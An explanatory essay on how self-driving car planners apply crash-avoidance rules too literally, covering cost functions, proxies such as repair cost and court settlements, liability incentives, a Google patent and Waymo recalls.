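# When self-driving cars follow crash-avoidance rules too literally

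## How a self-driving car follows a crash rule, and what "too literally" means

In a self-driving car, software does all the driving, at least on some roads. Engineers give the software rules about crashes, such as keeping clear of pedestrians, staying inside the lane, and taking the path with the least expected damage. The software applies each rule exactly as written, which sometimes leads to results the engineers never wanted. For example, a rule to minimise damage in dollars can make the car hit the cheaper of two vehicles, and a rule against causing any harm will keep the car parked if the software applies it strictly enough.

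Automated vehicles have driven on public roads since 1994, but Goodall (2014) knew of no earlier published work on the best way for a highly automated car to crash. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall argued that even a perfect car will sometimes crash, that some choices before a crash are moral ones, and that there is no obvious way to put human morals into software.

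### How a planner picks a path

The planner is the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path. Sensors supply estimates of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, people and objects, and the planner uses them to predict where each will be over the next few seconds. It then generates possible paths for the car, each a sequence of steering, braking and acceleration, and scores how bad each one is using a formula called the cost function. The planner picks the path with the lowest score, the car starts along it, and the process repeats with new sensor data.

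The software has to account for uncertainty in its predictions. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that represents the future position and speed of every other road user as a bell curve, with a most likely value and a spread around it.

Cost functions can be very plain. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give one for keeping a car on a desired path:

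$$J = C_1\sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\left|\delta(j+1)-\delta(j)\right|$$

Here $e(i)$ is the gap between the car's path and the desired path at the $i$-th of $N$ moments, and $\delta$ is the steering angle. Engineers choose the weights $C_1$ and $C_2$ to balance accuracy against smoothness. A larger $C_2$ makes the steering less abrupt but lets the car drift a little from the desired path.

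For crashes, Goodall proposed what he called a primitive form of the function the planner should minimise:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

$X$ is the set of possible outcomes if the car takes a certain path, $s(x)$ is how severe outcome $x$ would be, and $P(x \mid X)$ is the probability of that outcome on that path. The planner multiplies each outcome's severity by its probability and adds up the results.

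In Goodall's example, a car is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on in a moderate crash, or try to squeeze past on the right. Squeezing past works only if the bus swings back. If it doesn't, the two collide at their front corners, which carries a greater risk of injury than a full frontal crash. Goodall gives no numbers, but invented ones on a scale from 0 to 100 show how the formula works.

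| Path | Outcome | Probability | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the bus head-on | Moderate crash | 1.0 | 40 | 40 |
| Squeeze past | Bus swings back, no crash | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past | Bus stays, severe corner crash | 0.9 | 70 | 63 |

The head-on path scores 40 and the squeeze scores 63, so the planner picks the head-on crash. It would pick the squeeze if the chance of the bus swinging back rose above 3 in 7, about 43%. It would also pick the squeeze if someone had set the severity of the corner crash at 44 instead of 70, since 0.9 × 44 is 39.6, even with no change to the bus or the bridge. Goodall considered the outcomes and probabilities the hardest part technically and the severity function the hardest part morally, because it puts death, injury and property damage on one scale.

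The idea is still in use. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) presents a way to compute risk from the probability and severity of a collision, fast enough for real-time planning. The method assigns different severities to different collision geometries. Tolksdorf and colleagues also define risk as expected collision severity.

### Hard constraints and weighted costs

A cost function lets the planner trade any goal against any other. If it includes both smooth steering and collision avoidance, a large enough gain in smoothness could in principle outweigh a collision. Engineers can give the collision a million times more weight, but Gerdes and Thornton warn that weights of such different sizes cause mathematical problems and can produce rapidly changing or extreme control inputs. Their alternative is a hard constraint, a rule the planner may never break. The planner discards every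 path that breaks the constraint and compares only the remaining ones, however abrupt the steering they need.

Sometimes no path satisfies every constraint. Gerdes and Thornton call this a dilemma situation, and mathematically the problem is infeasible. Each added constraint makes this more likely. Because the car must still do something, engineers commonly use soft constraints, which work like hard ones until the problem becomes infeasible, at which point breaking them adds a very large penalty. Engineers can then rank the rules by the size of their penalties.

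A car behaves differently depending on whether a rule is written as a hard constraint or a penalty. Gerdes and Thornton simulated both versions with the same two-lane road, shoulder and obstacle blocking the car's lane. When both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there, and together they form a bigger obstacle for the next vehicle. When crossing the centre line in a passing zone carries only a low penalty, and the constraint against hitting other vehicles still applies, the car passes on the left if no traffic is coming.

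### Crashes that no planner can avoid

So far the rules have mostly concerned avoiding a collision. *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (Lin, 2016) distinguishes this from crash optimisation, which means choosing the path likely to do the least harm when every available path ends in a collision. Such a situation is a forced choice.

The philosopher Lin argues that a car cannot always avoid an ethical choice by braking or handing control to a person. He says hard braking is dangerous on a wet road or when another vehicle is close behind. He also cites simulator experiments in which people needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the situation, while a typical accident allows one or two seconds.

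A better reply would be that a good enough car never gets into a forced choice. It would have to avoid what Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, call an inevitable collision state, from which a collision eventually follows whatever the robot does next. A car that never entered such a state would never crash. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If something 20 metres ahead blocks the full width of the road, the car is already in an inevitable collision state.

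Real planners cannot guarantee this. According to *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems*, finding all of these states quickly is hard even for a simple model of a vehicle among stationary objects, and with moving objects the software would need to know their motion for an unlimited time ahead. On-board sensors also provide only partial and uncertain knowledge, and *Achievable safety of driverless ground vehicles* (Benenson, Fraichard and Parent, 2008) concludes that the usual notion of safety does not apply to a car with such limited knowledge.

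Goodall argues in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that travel at any reasonable speed carries some risk, even with perfect sensing and hardware that never fails. His clearest example is a car waiting at a traffic signal, with queued vehicles on every side, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with complete knowledge of its surroundings and no reaction delay, the car has nowhere to go.

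In *Will the driver Seat Ever be Empty?*, Fraichard describes a weaker guarantee that engineers can meet, which he calls passive motion safety. If a collision must happen, the self-driving car will be at rest when it does. Goodall's car at the signal meets that standard, but the truck still hits it. Forced choices are therefore possible for any car. They may be uncommon, though, and Gerdes and Thornton expect that careful control design could make collisions of any kind very rare.

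### Literal rule-following and its look-alikes

Literal rule-following means doing what a rule's wording requires even when that defeats the rule's purpose. People usually avoid this without noticing, because they know roughly what a rule is for. Software has only the formula that engineers made from the wording.

Some odd stops and collisions have other causes. The car that halts in its lane and stays there may have sensors that registered a shadow as a solid object, which is a perception error rather than a fault in the rule. Or a programmer may have entered the position of the centre line incorrectly, so that the car treats the middle of its own lane as forbidden. That is a coding bug, because the program departs from the rule its authors meant to write. Or the rule's authors may have decided, after careful thought, that a car should wait behind an obstacle, while the drivers stuck behind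 it think otherwise. Those drivers disagree with the authors about values, and the car is doing what the authors intended. A car follows a rule too literally when it perceives its surroundings accurately and its code matches the rule, but the rule's authors, on seeing the result, would say they did not mean that.

This last condition takes some care to apply. Gerdes and Thornton describe a car that minimises total harm by injuring its own occupant more severely to spare others. The owner may object strongly, but if the designers wanted to minimise total harm, the car did what they intended, and the dispute is about whether that goal was right. A car that hits a helmeted motorcyclist because the helmet improves the odds of survival is harder to classify, since the people who wrote the rule presumably also wanted riders to wear helmets.

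Some recent driving software fails in a way that none of these descriptions covers. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested six driving models, large neural networks that turn camera images directly into a path. The researchers drew pedestrians and stationary cars into real driving scenes, at spots the car would reach in half a second to two seconds, and compared each model's plan with and without the object. Most of the plans barely changed. In the most favourable case, a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, the model's plan was still unsafe 62% of the time. Excluding scenes where even hard braking could not have prevented the collision made little difference.

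Two of the models write out their reasoning before they produce a path. With pedestrians, that text often identified the hazard, but the path usually continued ahead anyway. So the models had detected the person, and they had no written rule to take too literally. After a short round of extra training on edited scenes, one of the other four models learned to brake hard. The most likely explanation for the failure to stop is a gap in training, because ordinary driving recordings contain few emergencies.

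Where literal rule-following is the right diagnosis, the rule itself has usually gone wrong in one of three ways.

A crash rule may use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what matters. For example, repair cost is a proxy for harm. The rule works as long as the two rise and fall together, but when they don't, the planner minimizes repair cost rather than harm.

The cost function may omit something that matters. Tolksdorf and colleagues tested this by running their planner through 683 simulated traffic scenarios with three versions of the function: one counted only the risk to the self-driving car, one counted only the risk to other road users, and one averaged the two. At a T-junction, the version that counted only the car's own risk turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two waited. Compared with that version, the average lowered the risk score of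 each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The version that ignored the car's own risk did worst overall, so leaving out the occupants was also a mistake. These scores are on the planner's own scale and don't measure injuries. In the simulations, the other vehicles kept to fixed paths whatever the car did, and the researchers set by hand the uncertainty assigned to those vehicles about the car's movements.

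Or the rule may lack an exception. "Do not cross the lane boundary" is a good rule on nearly every stretch of road, but the simulated car behind the obstacle had no exception for when its lane is blocked and the next one is empty.

A single rule can have more than one of these faults.

### Asimov's first law as a crash rule

Goodall's first illustration is from Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which robots must follow three laws. Under the first law, with "automated vehicle" in place of "robot", an automated vehicle may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. This sounds like an unobjectionable statement of what people want from a car.

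Goodall then reads the law literally. On this reading, it prohibits sudden braking, even to avoid a collision, because sudden braking gives the occupants whiplash, which is a form of harm. He adds that a car under this law might never shift into gear, because pulling out of the driveway into traffic carries some risk of injuring someone. He compares the car to a robot surgeon described by the machine-ethics writers Wallach and Allen, which cannot make the first incision of a life-saving operation.

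The whiplash argument leaves out part of the law. If the car does not brake, its occupants come to harm through inaction, which the same sentence also forbids. The full law therefore forbids both braking and not braking. No action can satisfy it, so the car's behavior depends on whatever fallback its programmers supplied. Goodall does say that such rules call for common sense when there is a conflict within a single rule. That describes this case better than the whiplash argument does, though it is no more reassuring.

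Goodall's formula solves the braking problem. If whiplash has a severity of 2 and a probability of 1, braking scores 2. If the collision has a severity of 60 and a probability of 0.9, not braking scores 54, so the car brakes. The law had no way to distinguish greater harms from lesser ones, and no exception for a small harm that prevents a large one.

The problem of the car that never leaves the driveway is harder to solve. A parked car has an expected severity of practically zero, while a trip with a one-in-a-million chance of a crash of severity 50 scores 0.00005. A planner that only minimised Goodall's formula would therefore stay at home, just as one under Asimov's law would. The formula leaves out the value of getting somewhere, which working planners include. Gerdes and Thornton count mobility among the goals, and Tolksdorf and colleagues combine risk with travel efficiency in one calculation.

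Nobody proposes to install Asimov's laws in a car unchanged. Goodall says that Asimov devised them as a literary device to expose the flaws of such a system. Gerdes and Thornton point out that the first law presupposes a concept of harm, which a car does not have, and they suggest rules about collisions instead, since software can work with those. Such a rule allows the car to brake even if braking might cause whiplash, because whiplash is not a collision. But the rule uses collision as a proxy for harm, and they openly accept that the car might therefore cause heavy property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury, which could be the worse result if only total cost counted.

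Goodall blames the bad outcomes on "computers' inherent literalness and humans' inability to articulate our own morals". Computers apply every rule literally, including the rules that work well, so literalness cannot explain why some rules fail and others don't. That depends on the people who wrote them. In the whiplash case, anyone can articulate the moral view that the car should brake. The difficulty is thinking of every such case in advance, and Goodall calls the attempt to keep adding rules somewhat futile, because cars will go on meeting freak accidents and new road designs. In the case of the bus on the bridge, he asks whether the car should consider how many passengers the bus carries and whether they are children. People disagree about that, and writing the rules more carefully would not settle it.

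### What each kind of evidence can prove

Whiplash and the driveway are thought experiments. They fix the facts and work out what a rule implies, and one good case is enough to show that a rule has a consequence the people who wrote it would reject. Lin compares the method to sending spiders into space to learn how weak gravity affects their webs, an experiment that is valid even though no spiders live there. But a thought experiment cannot show that any manufacturer uses the rule, or that a car could obtain the facts the case assumes. Gerdes and Thornton raise this second problem for cases in which the car chooses which vehicle to hit by make and model, because object recognition in 2016 was too unreliable for such fine distinctions.

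A simulation shows what a particular piece of software does under conditions the researchers chose, and it can isolate a cause very well. The scenes Theodoridis and colleagues compared differ only in the inserted object and its shadow, so any change in the plan comes from the object. However, they scored one plan from one moment, and a car on the road would plan again a fraction of a second later. Simulations of this kind also don't show how often the conditions arise in traffic.

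Crash records are evidence of real collisions on real roads, but they are often weak evidence of the cause, because the same collision can result from a misread sensor, a bug or a rule that worked as written. A recall report can help. Manufacturers file these reports with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, to describe a safety defect and its remedy. If the remedy rewrites a driving rule, that suggests that the rule contributed to the problem. Crash records also provide little information about rare events until the mileage is very large. Goodall cites a calculation from US data for 2009, when human drivers had about one vehicle in a fatal crash per 65 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to cover 300 million miles without a fatal crash before anyone could say with 99% confidence that it did better, since at the human rate the chance of driving that far without one is $e^{-300/65}$,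 or about 1%.

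## Minimising damage measured in money

Goodall's crash formula needs a common scale of severity, and he considers dollars the most obvious choice, with damage estimates from the insurance industry. Under this rule, the car takes the available path with the lowest expected damage in dollars.

The rule is attractive because it can use existing cost figures. Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, notes that insurers have long experience of pricing property damage, but that injuries and deaths are much harder to price. An engineer who adopts the rule therefore has good figures for damage to the vehicles but poor ones for harm to their occupants.

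### The cheaper of two cars

Suppose a self-driving car faces a forced choice between hitting vehicle A and hitting vehicle B. The expected damage from hitting vehicle $i$ is

$$C_i = D_i + q_i v$$

where $D_i$ is the damage to the vehicle, $q_i$ is the chance that someone inside suffers an injury, and $v$ is the price of an injury. Damage to the self-driving car itself drops out if it is the same either way.

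If both vehicles carry the same injury risk, the injury terms cancel and the planner compares only $D_A$ with $D_B$. It hits the vehicle whose damage would cost less. That is usually the cheaper vehicle, because its parts cost less and an insurer writes a car off once repairs would cost more than the car is worth. This is why, in Goodall's result, the car collides with the less expensive of two vehicles.

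When damage is measured in money, writing off an old car can count for less than damaging a newer one. Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a collision would make car A, which is old, a total loss at $4,000, with a 3% chance of injuring someone inside. Car B is newer and would need $15,000 of repairs, with a 1% chance of injury. A's damage counts for about a quarter as much as B's, even though A is destroyed and B can be repaired.

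| Price of an injury | Cost of hitting A | Cost of hitting B | Planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4,000 | $15,000 | A |
| $100,000 | $7,000 | $16,000 | A |
| $550,000 | $20,500 | $20,500 | Tie |
| $1,000,000 | $34,000 | $25,000 | B |

The two costs are equal when $4{,}000 + 0.03v = 15{,}000 + 0.01v$, which gives $v = 550{,}000$. Below that price the planner picks A, although A's occupants are three times as likely to get hurt. Over a hundred such crashes, always hitting A instead of B would save $1.1 million in bodywork but injure three people on average instead of one.

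An engineer could keep the rule and set a higher price on injuries, which would fix this example. But the car's choice would then depend on that price, and if it comes from ordinary insurance claims, many of which are for whiplash and bruises, it will be far below $550,000. The example's numbers are also less contrived than they may look, because cheap cars are often old, and old cars tend to protect their occupants less well. Repair cost would then be a bad proxy for harm, since it would tend to be lowest where the people are most at risk.

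A second reply is that the car can't know what other vehicles are worth, and in 2016 Gerdes and Thornton doubted that cars could recognise makes and models. But even a rough estimate of a vehicle's age and class would be enough to produce the bias, and better recognition would make it more consistent.

Goodall also objects that when a severe collision is likely to injure someone, the money rule favours hitting the vehicle with the better safety rating, or the motorcyclist wearing a helmet. Pricing injuries perfectly would not fix this. Goodall proposed a safety metric independent of insurance standards, and suggested starting from the value-of-life estimates used in medicine and organ transplants.

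### Official prices for deaths and injuries

Governments put a price on preventing deaths. When Goodall wrote in 2016, the US Department of Transportation recommended spending $9.1 million to prevent one fatality, and it has raised the figure since. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. They infer it from, for example, the extra wages people demand for hazardous jobs and the prices they pay for smoke alarms.

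Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $91 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of their own death. Together they would pay $9.1 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. The life saved is called "statistical" because nobody knows whose it is. Nobody has agreed to die for $9.1 million. A highway agency can use the figure to decide whether a new guard rail is worth building, by comparing its cost with the small risks it removes for many drivers.

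Serious injuries have been priced too. In its study of what US crashes cost in 2010, NHTSA estimated the average cost per person of a death and of a critical injury, the most severe grade that victims survive, which often leaves them disabled for life. Whether a death or a critical injury costs more depends on which costs are included.

| What the measure counts | Critical injury | Death |
|---|---|---|
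| Medical care only | About $384,000 | About $11,000 |
| All economic costs, including lost work | About $1.0 million | About $1.4 million |
| Economic costs plus lost quality of life | About $5.6 million | About $9.1 million |

A death costs more than a critical injury on the two broader measures, but only about one thirty-fourth as much on medical care alone, because someone who dies quickly needs little treatment and a survivor may need decades of it. A planner set to minimise medical costs would therefore rate killing a pedestrian as better than leaving the same pedestrian paralysed. No engineer would want that, but someone could plausibly choose the measure because medical bills are well documented and clearly related to injury.

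Measuring harm by damages paid can have the same effect, though less reliably. A survivor can claim for future care, lost earnings and pain. After a death, relatives in many US states can claim mainly for lost support, so the death of a retired person with no dependants may cost a company far less than a disabling injury to the same person. An insurer pays the same amount for either once damages exceed the policy limit.

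The broadest measure avoids that problem, but it is still unsuitable for some crashes. The value of a statistical life describes how people trade money against small risks of death, while a forced choice can involve a risk close to certainty. Most people who would pay $91 to remove a tiny risk of death would not sell their lives for $9.1 million. Similarly, rescuers don't abandon trapped miners once the cost exceeds $9.1 million per miner.

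One way to allow for this is to make the cost of a possible death rise more than in proportion to its probability. However, this can lead the planner to accept more expected deaths. Suppose one path gives one person a 90% chance of dying, and another gives each of 100 people a 1% chance. If cost is proportional to probability, the planner picks the first path, because it has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has 1.0. With the steeper weighting, it would pick the second, which spares the person in grave danger but causes slightly more deaths on average. People who understand the arithmetic can still disagree about which path is better.

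The sum could also include lost time. Goodall gives the department's value for lost time in personal travel as $26.44 an hour. At $9.1 million per death, about 344,000 hours of travel equal one life. If a planner added the two figures together, saving a million passengers 21 minutes each would offset one death. Road agencies make similar trade-offs whenever they set speed limits, though usually less explicitly. In a planner, the trade-off would be written into the code and apply on every trip.

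### Pedestrian buffers set by court settlements

Minimising damage measured in money can do harm even when a car does not have to choose between crashes. Whenever a self-driving car passes a pedestrian, its planner sets how much room to leave. Goodall imagines an algorithm that adjusts this buffer by district, using civil settlements paid to injured pedestrians as a seemingly reasonable measure of how severe injuries are there. If pedestrians in some districts settled for less because they were poor, the car would give people there smaller buffers and hit them slightly more often.

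A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the car keeps a distance of $d$ metres, every extra half metre halves the chance $p$ of hitting a pedestrian, and every extra metre costs an amount $k$ in slower or more awkward driving. With an average settlement of $S$, the planner minimises

$$S\,p(d) + k\,d, \qquad p(d) = p_0\,2^{-2d}$$

where $p_0$ is the chance of a collision with no buffer at all. The lowest point comes where $S\,p(d) = k/(2\ln 2)$. The right-hand side is the same in every district, so the chance of a collision is inversely proportional to the settlement. If pedestrians in one district settle for $400,000 and those in another for $200,000, the car keeps half a metre less distance in the second district and is twice as likely to hit someone there. The numbers and the halving rule are invented, and a different relation between distance and risk would change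 the size of the gap. The direction stays the same as long as more room means less risk.

In the model, the expected payout per pedestrian passed, $S\,p(d)$, is equal in the two districts, so an auditor who looked only at money would conclude that the car treats the districts identically. New data wouldn't correct the rule either, because the additional people hit in the poorer district would also settle for less, keeping the average settlement there low.

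This is a fairly pure example of following a rule literally, because the people who wrote the rule never meant it to protect people according to their income. It is still a thought experiment, since Goodall names no company that sets buffers this way.

### Companies that minimise what they pay

The engineers discussed so far use money as a stand-in for harm. Casey (2017) argues in *Amoral Machines* that the companies building these cars will care about the money itself. A company that maximises profit has a financial reason to reduce only the harm it must pay for, and liability law determines which harm that is. Casey takes the idea from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who advised anyone who wanted to understand the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about avoiding fines and prison.

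In Casey's main example, five teenagers chase a ball into the street from behind parked cars. A self-driving car can't stop in time. It can either hit them or swerve so sharply that it overturns and injures its one passenger. Casey considers this crash under two laws.

Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm its car causes, whoever was at fault. Under the contributory negligence rule, it owes nothing to victims whose own carelessness helped cause the accident, such as the teenagers, who ran out without looking. Casey gives no sums, so suppose each injured person would receive $1 million.

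| Law | Hit the five teenagers | Swerve and injure the passenger | Cheaper for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5 million | $1 million | Swerve |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $1 million | Hit the teenagers |

The people, speeds and injuries are the same in both rows. Casey concludes that robots built for profit will minimise liability rather than act as morally as possible, and that anyone who dislikes the result should try to change the law instead of lecturing engineers.

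Most US states fall between these two extremes and reduce a careless victim's damages by the victim's share of the blame. If the teenagers bear a share $f$ of the blame, hitting them costs the company $5(1-f)$ million dollars and swerving still costs 1 million, so the company saves money by swerving until the teenagers' share passes 80%. Many states cancel the claim once the victim is mostly to blame, which lowers that threshold to about 50%. Casey's conclusion still holds, because the car's choice depends on a legal detail, but in a wide range of cases the cheaper choice also injures fewer people.

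Lawmakers could move that line in either direction. JURIST's *A Review of “The Reasonable Robot”* (2020) describes the legal scholar Ryan Abbott's proposal to hold self-driving cars to the same standard as human drivers. A human driver who can't stop for a child darting into the road usually owes nothing, whereas the maker of a self-driving car might have to pay under strict product liability. Abbott wants to remove that difference to encourage more companies to build and sell self-driving cars. By Casey's reasoning, the reform would also give companies less financial reason to avoid hitting the child. Abbott could still be right overall if the additional self-driving cars prevented more deaths than the weaker incentive caused.

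Even under strict liability, a company that pays for all the harm still pays less for injuring a low earner than a high earner, because damages include lost earnings. A car that could guess people's incomes would have the same bias as the settlement-based buffers.

Casey's opening story gives some reason to doubt how well the argument predicts what companies do. In October 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive, Christoph von Hugo, implied that the company's future cars would save their occupants even if pedestrians died as a result. The remark caused an uproar, and within days Mercedes claimed that reporters had misquoted him and that it sought the highest possible safety for all road users. Fear of losing customers was apparently enough to prompt this response, without a court ruling or a change in the law. However, Mercedes changed only a public statement, which is weak evidence about its software.

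Casey anticipates this kind of objection in a footnote. He lists insurance, technical limits, consumer psychology, media backlash and uncertainty about the courts among the things his example leaves out, and says they would make the cars' behaviour more nuanced but not more ethical. That conclusion seems too hasty, because customers who punish a company for conduct they find repugnant give it a financial reason, in addition to the legal one, to take their moral views into account. That reason will be weak when outsiders can't easily see the conduct, such as keeping a slightly smaller buffer in certain districts.

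Litigation gives companies another reason for caution. Goodall describes an imagined lawsuit in 2034 in which a victim's lawyer asks the lead software designer why the car didn't swerve. Investigators can reconstruct a self-driving car's options and calculations from its records, which they could never do with a panicking driver. A cost function that listed the expected payout for each possible victim would badly hurt the company's case with a jury. A company trying to minimise liability might therefore avoid stating that aim so plainly, or might drop it altogether.

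Casey cites Tesla's approach to speed as evidence of this incentive. Tesla's driver-assistance system ties a car's speed closely to the posted limit, which he regards as the company following the law instead of asking which speed is morally best. Goodall, however, reports that Google has acknowledged letting its cars exceed the limit to keep up with traffic when driving slower would be dangerous. Neither example clearly shows whether the company was motivated by liability or safety, because a company that cared only about preventing crashes might make either choice.

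Even if Casey is right, the car in the second row of the table is doing what the company wants but failing to serve the law's purpose. Courts award damages partly so that those who cause harm will bear its cost. A company that minimises damages follows that rule exactly, but the teenagers still get hit.

Casey compares the calculation companies are likely to make with a formula from another American judge, Learned Hand. Under Hand's test, someone is careless if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Hand meant the loss to society, but Casey expects companies to count only their own losses. As evidence that advanced robots already multiply outcomes by probabilities, he quotes a passage from Goodall's 2016 article in which Goodall describes a patent.

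### Google's patent on risk and information

In July 2014 Google obtained US patent 8,781,669, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014). It describes how a car could decide whether to move to see better. In one example, the car has stopped behind a large truck that partly hides a traffic light. Moving into the left lane could raise its chance of reading the light correctly from 60% to 90%. The patent assigns a value of 100 to knowing the state of the light, so the move gains 30 points.

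The car then adds up the risks of moving. The software multiplies the magnitude of each bad event by its probability to get a penalty.

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
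| The camera loses other useful information | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses useful information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move spoils a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 |

Without a planned turn the penalties add up to 8. The move scores 30 − 8 = 22, which is above the example's threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. With a right turn planned, the penalties come to 58 and the car stays where it is.

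This is almost the same as Goodall's formula, which multiplies severity by probability, but the sum includes convenience as well as safety. Teller and Lombrozo also allow a passenger's annoyance to count as a bad event, and suggest a crash with a police car or ambulance may deserve a greater magnitude than a crash with another vehicle.

A car that followed these weights literally would accept any risk of hitting a pedestrian below 1 in 2,000 to avoid a detour, because the weights assign 50 to a spoiled turn and 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian. Few people would defend that trade. It went unnoticed in the example because the pedestrian risk there was only 1 in 100,000.

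The magnitudes aren't in any currency, and they don't fit the official prices. If 100,000 points stood for a death at $9.1 million, each point would be worth $91 and a missed turn would cost $4,550, or about 172 hours of travel at the department's rate. The inventors present their figures only as illustrations. The patent is good evidence that Google considered this kind of arithmetic and thought it worth protecting, but it doesn't establish that any car on the road uses the method or the numbers. The same inventors received further patents under the same title, Teller and Lombrozo (2015) for Google and Teller and Lombrozo (2022) for Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

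### Waymo's low damage score

A recall two years after that last patent involved something closer to a money rule. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo taxi in Phoenix, Arizona, was driving to collect a passenger through an alley with wooden utility poles on both sides, level with the road rather than behind a kerb. According to Wessling (2024), in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*, the car hit one of the poles at 8 miles per hour as it pulled over. The collision damaged the car and injured nobody.

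Waymo recalled the software in all 672 of its driverless vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo filed that June, the company explained that a car could hit a pole, or a similar permanent object, when four conditions held together:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
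2. The car's perception system had assigned the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car react and steer clear.

The report doesn't establish that the second condition would make a planner drive into something because the damage looked cheap, though it sounds like the rule that opened this section. The report doesn't mention money, and Waymo did not explain what the score measures or how the software computes it. The score might represent likely damage to the car, danger to people, repair costs, or some mixture. Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in the field for the cause of the defect.

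Some score of this kind is probably necessary, because a car that braked as hard for a plastic bag as for a concrete block would endanger the traffic behind it. The fourth condition suggests that the score did separate objects that matter from those that don't, since it implies that the car would not avoid the low-scoring pole for its own sake.

The reason for the low score is harder to establish. The perception system may have mistaken the pole for something soft, which would be a perception error. Waymo attributes the score to the perception system, which points towards this explanation. Alternatively, the software may have recognised a pole and given it a low score because hitting one at walking or jogging pace does little damage. That would be literal rule-following, because the software would have estimated the damage accurately when damage was the wrong thing to measure. Waymo described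 its software fix as improving the car's response to poles, which is compatible with either explanation. Wessling reports Waymo's account that the update corrects an error in the software, so an ordinary bug is also possible.

All four conditions had to hold for the collision to happen, so a hard road edge on the map would have prevented it whatever the score was. The planner probably treats a mapped edge as a hard constraint, or something close to one, and weighs an unmapped object by its score. Waymo updated the software and added the missing edges to its maps.

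A second recall over struck objects followed in May 2025 and covered 1,212 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked Waymo about seven collisions that occurred between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo disclosed nine more that occurred by December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to the way the software responded. It did not mention a damage score and again reported no cause.

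The two recalls could still share a cause. A chain is light and thin, so it might get a low damage score. But it is also hard to detect, which explains such collisions equally well without any score. NHTSA remarked, in a passage that EVMagz quotes, that some collisions in its wider investigation involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", but an object that is obvious to a person may not be obvious to a car's sensors. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* also lists collisions with parked vehicles. A parked car is expensive to hit, so a low damage score seems an unlikely reason for those collisions unless the score was badly wrong.

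NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, and Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025) links the closure to the two recalls. By then the agency had found 367 reports, 109 involving crashes and one involving an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

The software update did not end all contact with barriers. That same month, a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a parking lot, then moved forward and touched it at 2 miles per hour, according to a crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Since the car stopped for the arm, it had evidently detected it and not classified it as harmless. It is unclear why the car then moved forward.

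Waymo's more recent recalls concern other problems. *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (Geo News, 2026) lists recalls over illegally passing stopped school buses, entering flooded roads and driving into closed freeway construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

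## Choosing to hit the better-protected vehicle or rider

An engineer who distrusts dollar figures could count injuries instead. The car would then take the path with the least expected injury to everyone in the crash, whatever the vehicles cost. Gurney (2016), in *Crashing into the Unknown*, predicts that society will want self-driving cars to minimise harm in this way, regardless of who was at fault. But a car that follows this rule literally will steer towards whoever is most likely to escape unhurt, and that is often the person who took the most care.

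### Why the least injury means the safest target

Suppose the car faces a forced choice between several targets. The expected injury from hitting target $i$ is

$$H_i = O_i + T_i$$

where $O_i$ is the expected injury to the self-driving car's own occupants and $T_i$ is the expected injury to the people in or on the target. The planner picks the target with the smallest $H_i$.

Suppose two cars have the same weight and speed, and each carries one person. The self-driving car's occupants face the same danger whichever one it hits, so $O$ cancels and only $T$ matters. If the driver of the car with the better safety rating has a 10% chance of serious injury and the other driver has a 20% chance, the planner hits the car with the better rating. These numbers are invented, but any gap in the same direction gives the same result. Goodall limits the case to severe crashes because neither driver would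 get hurt in a gentle one.

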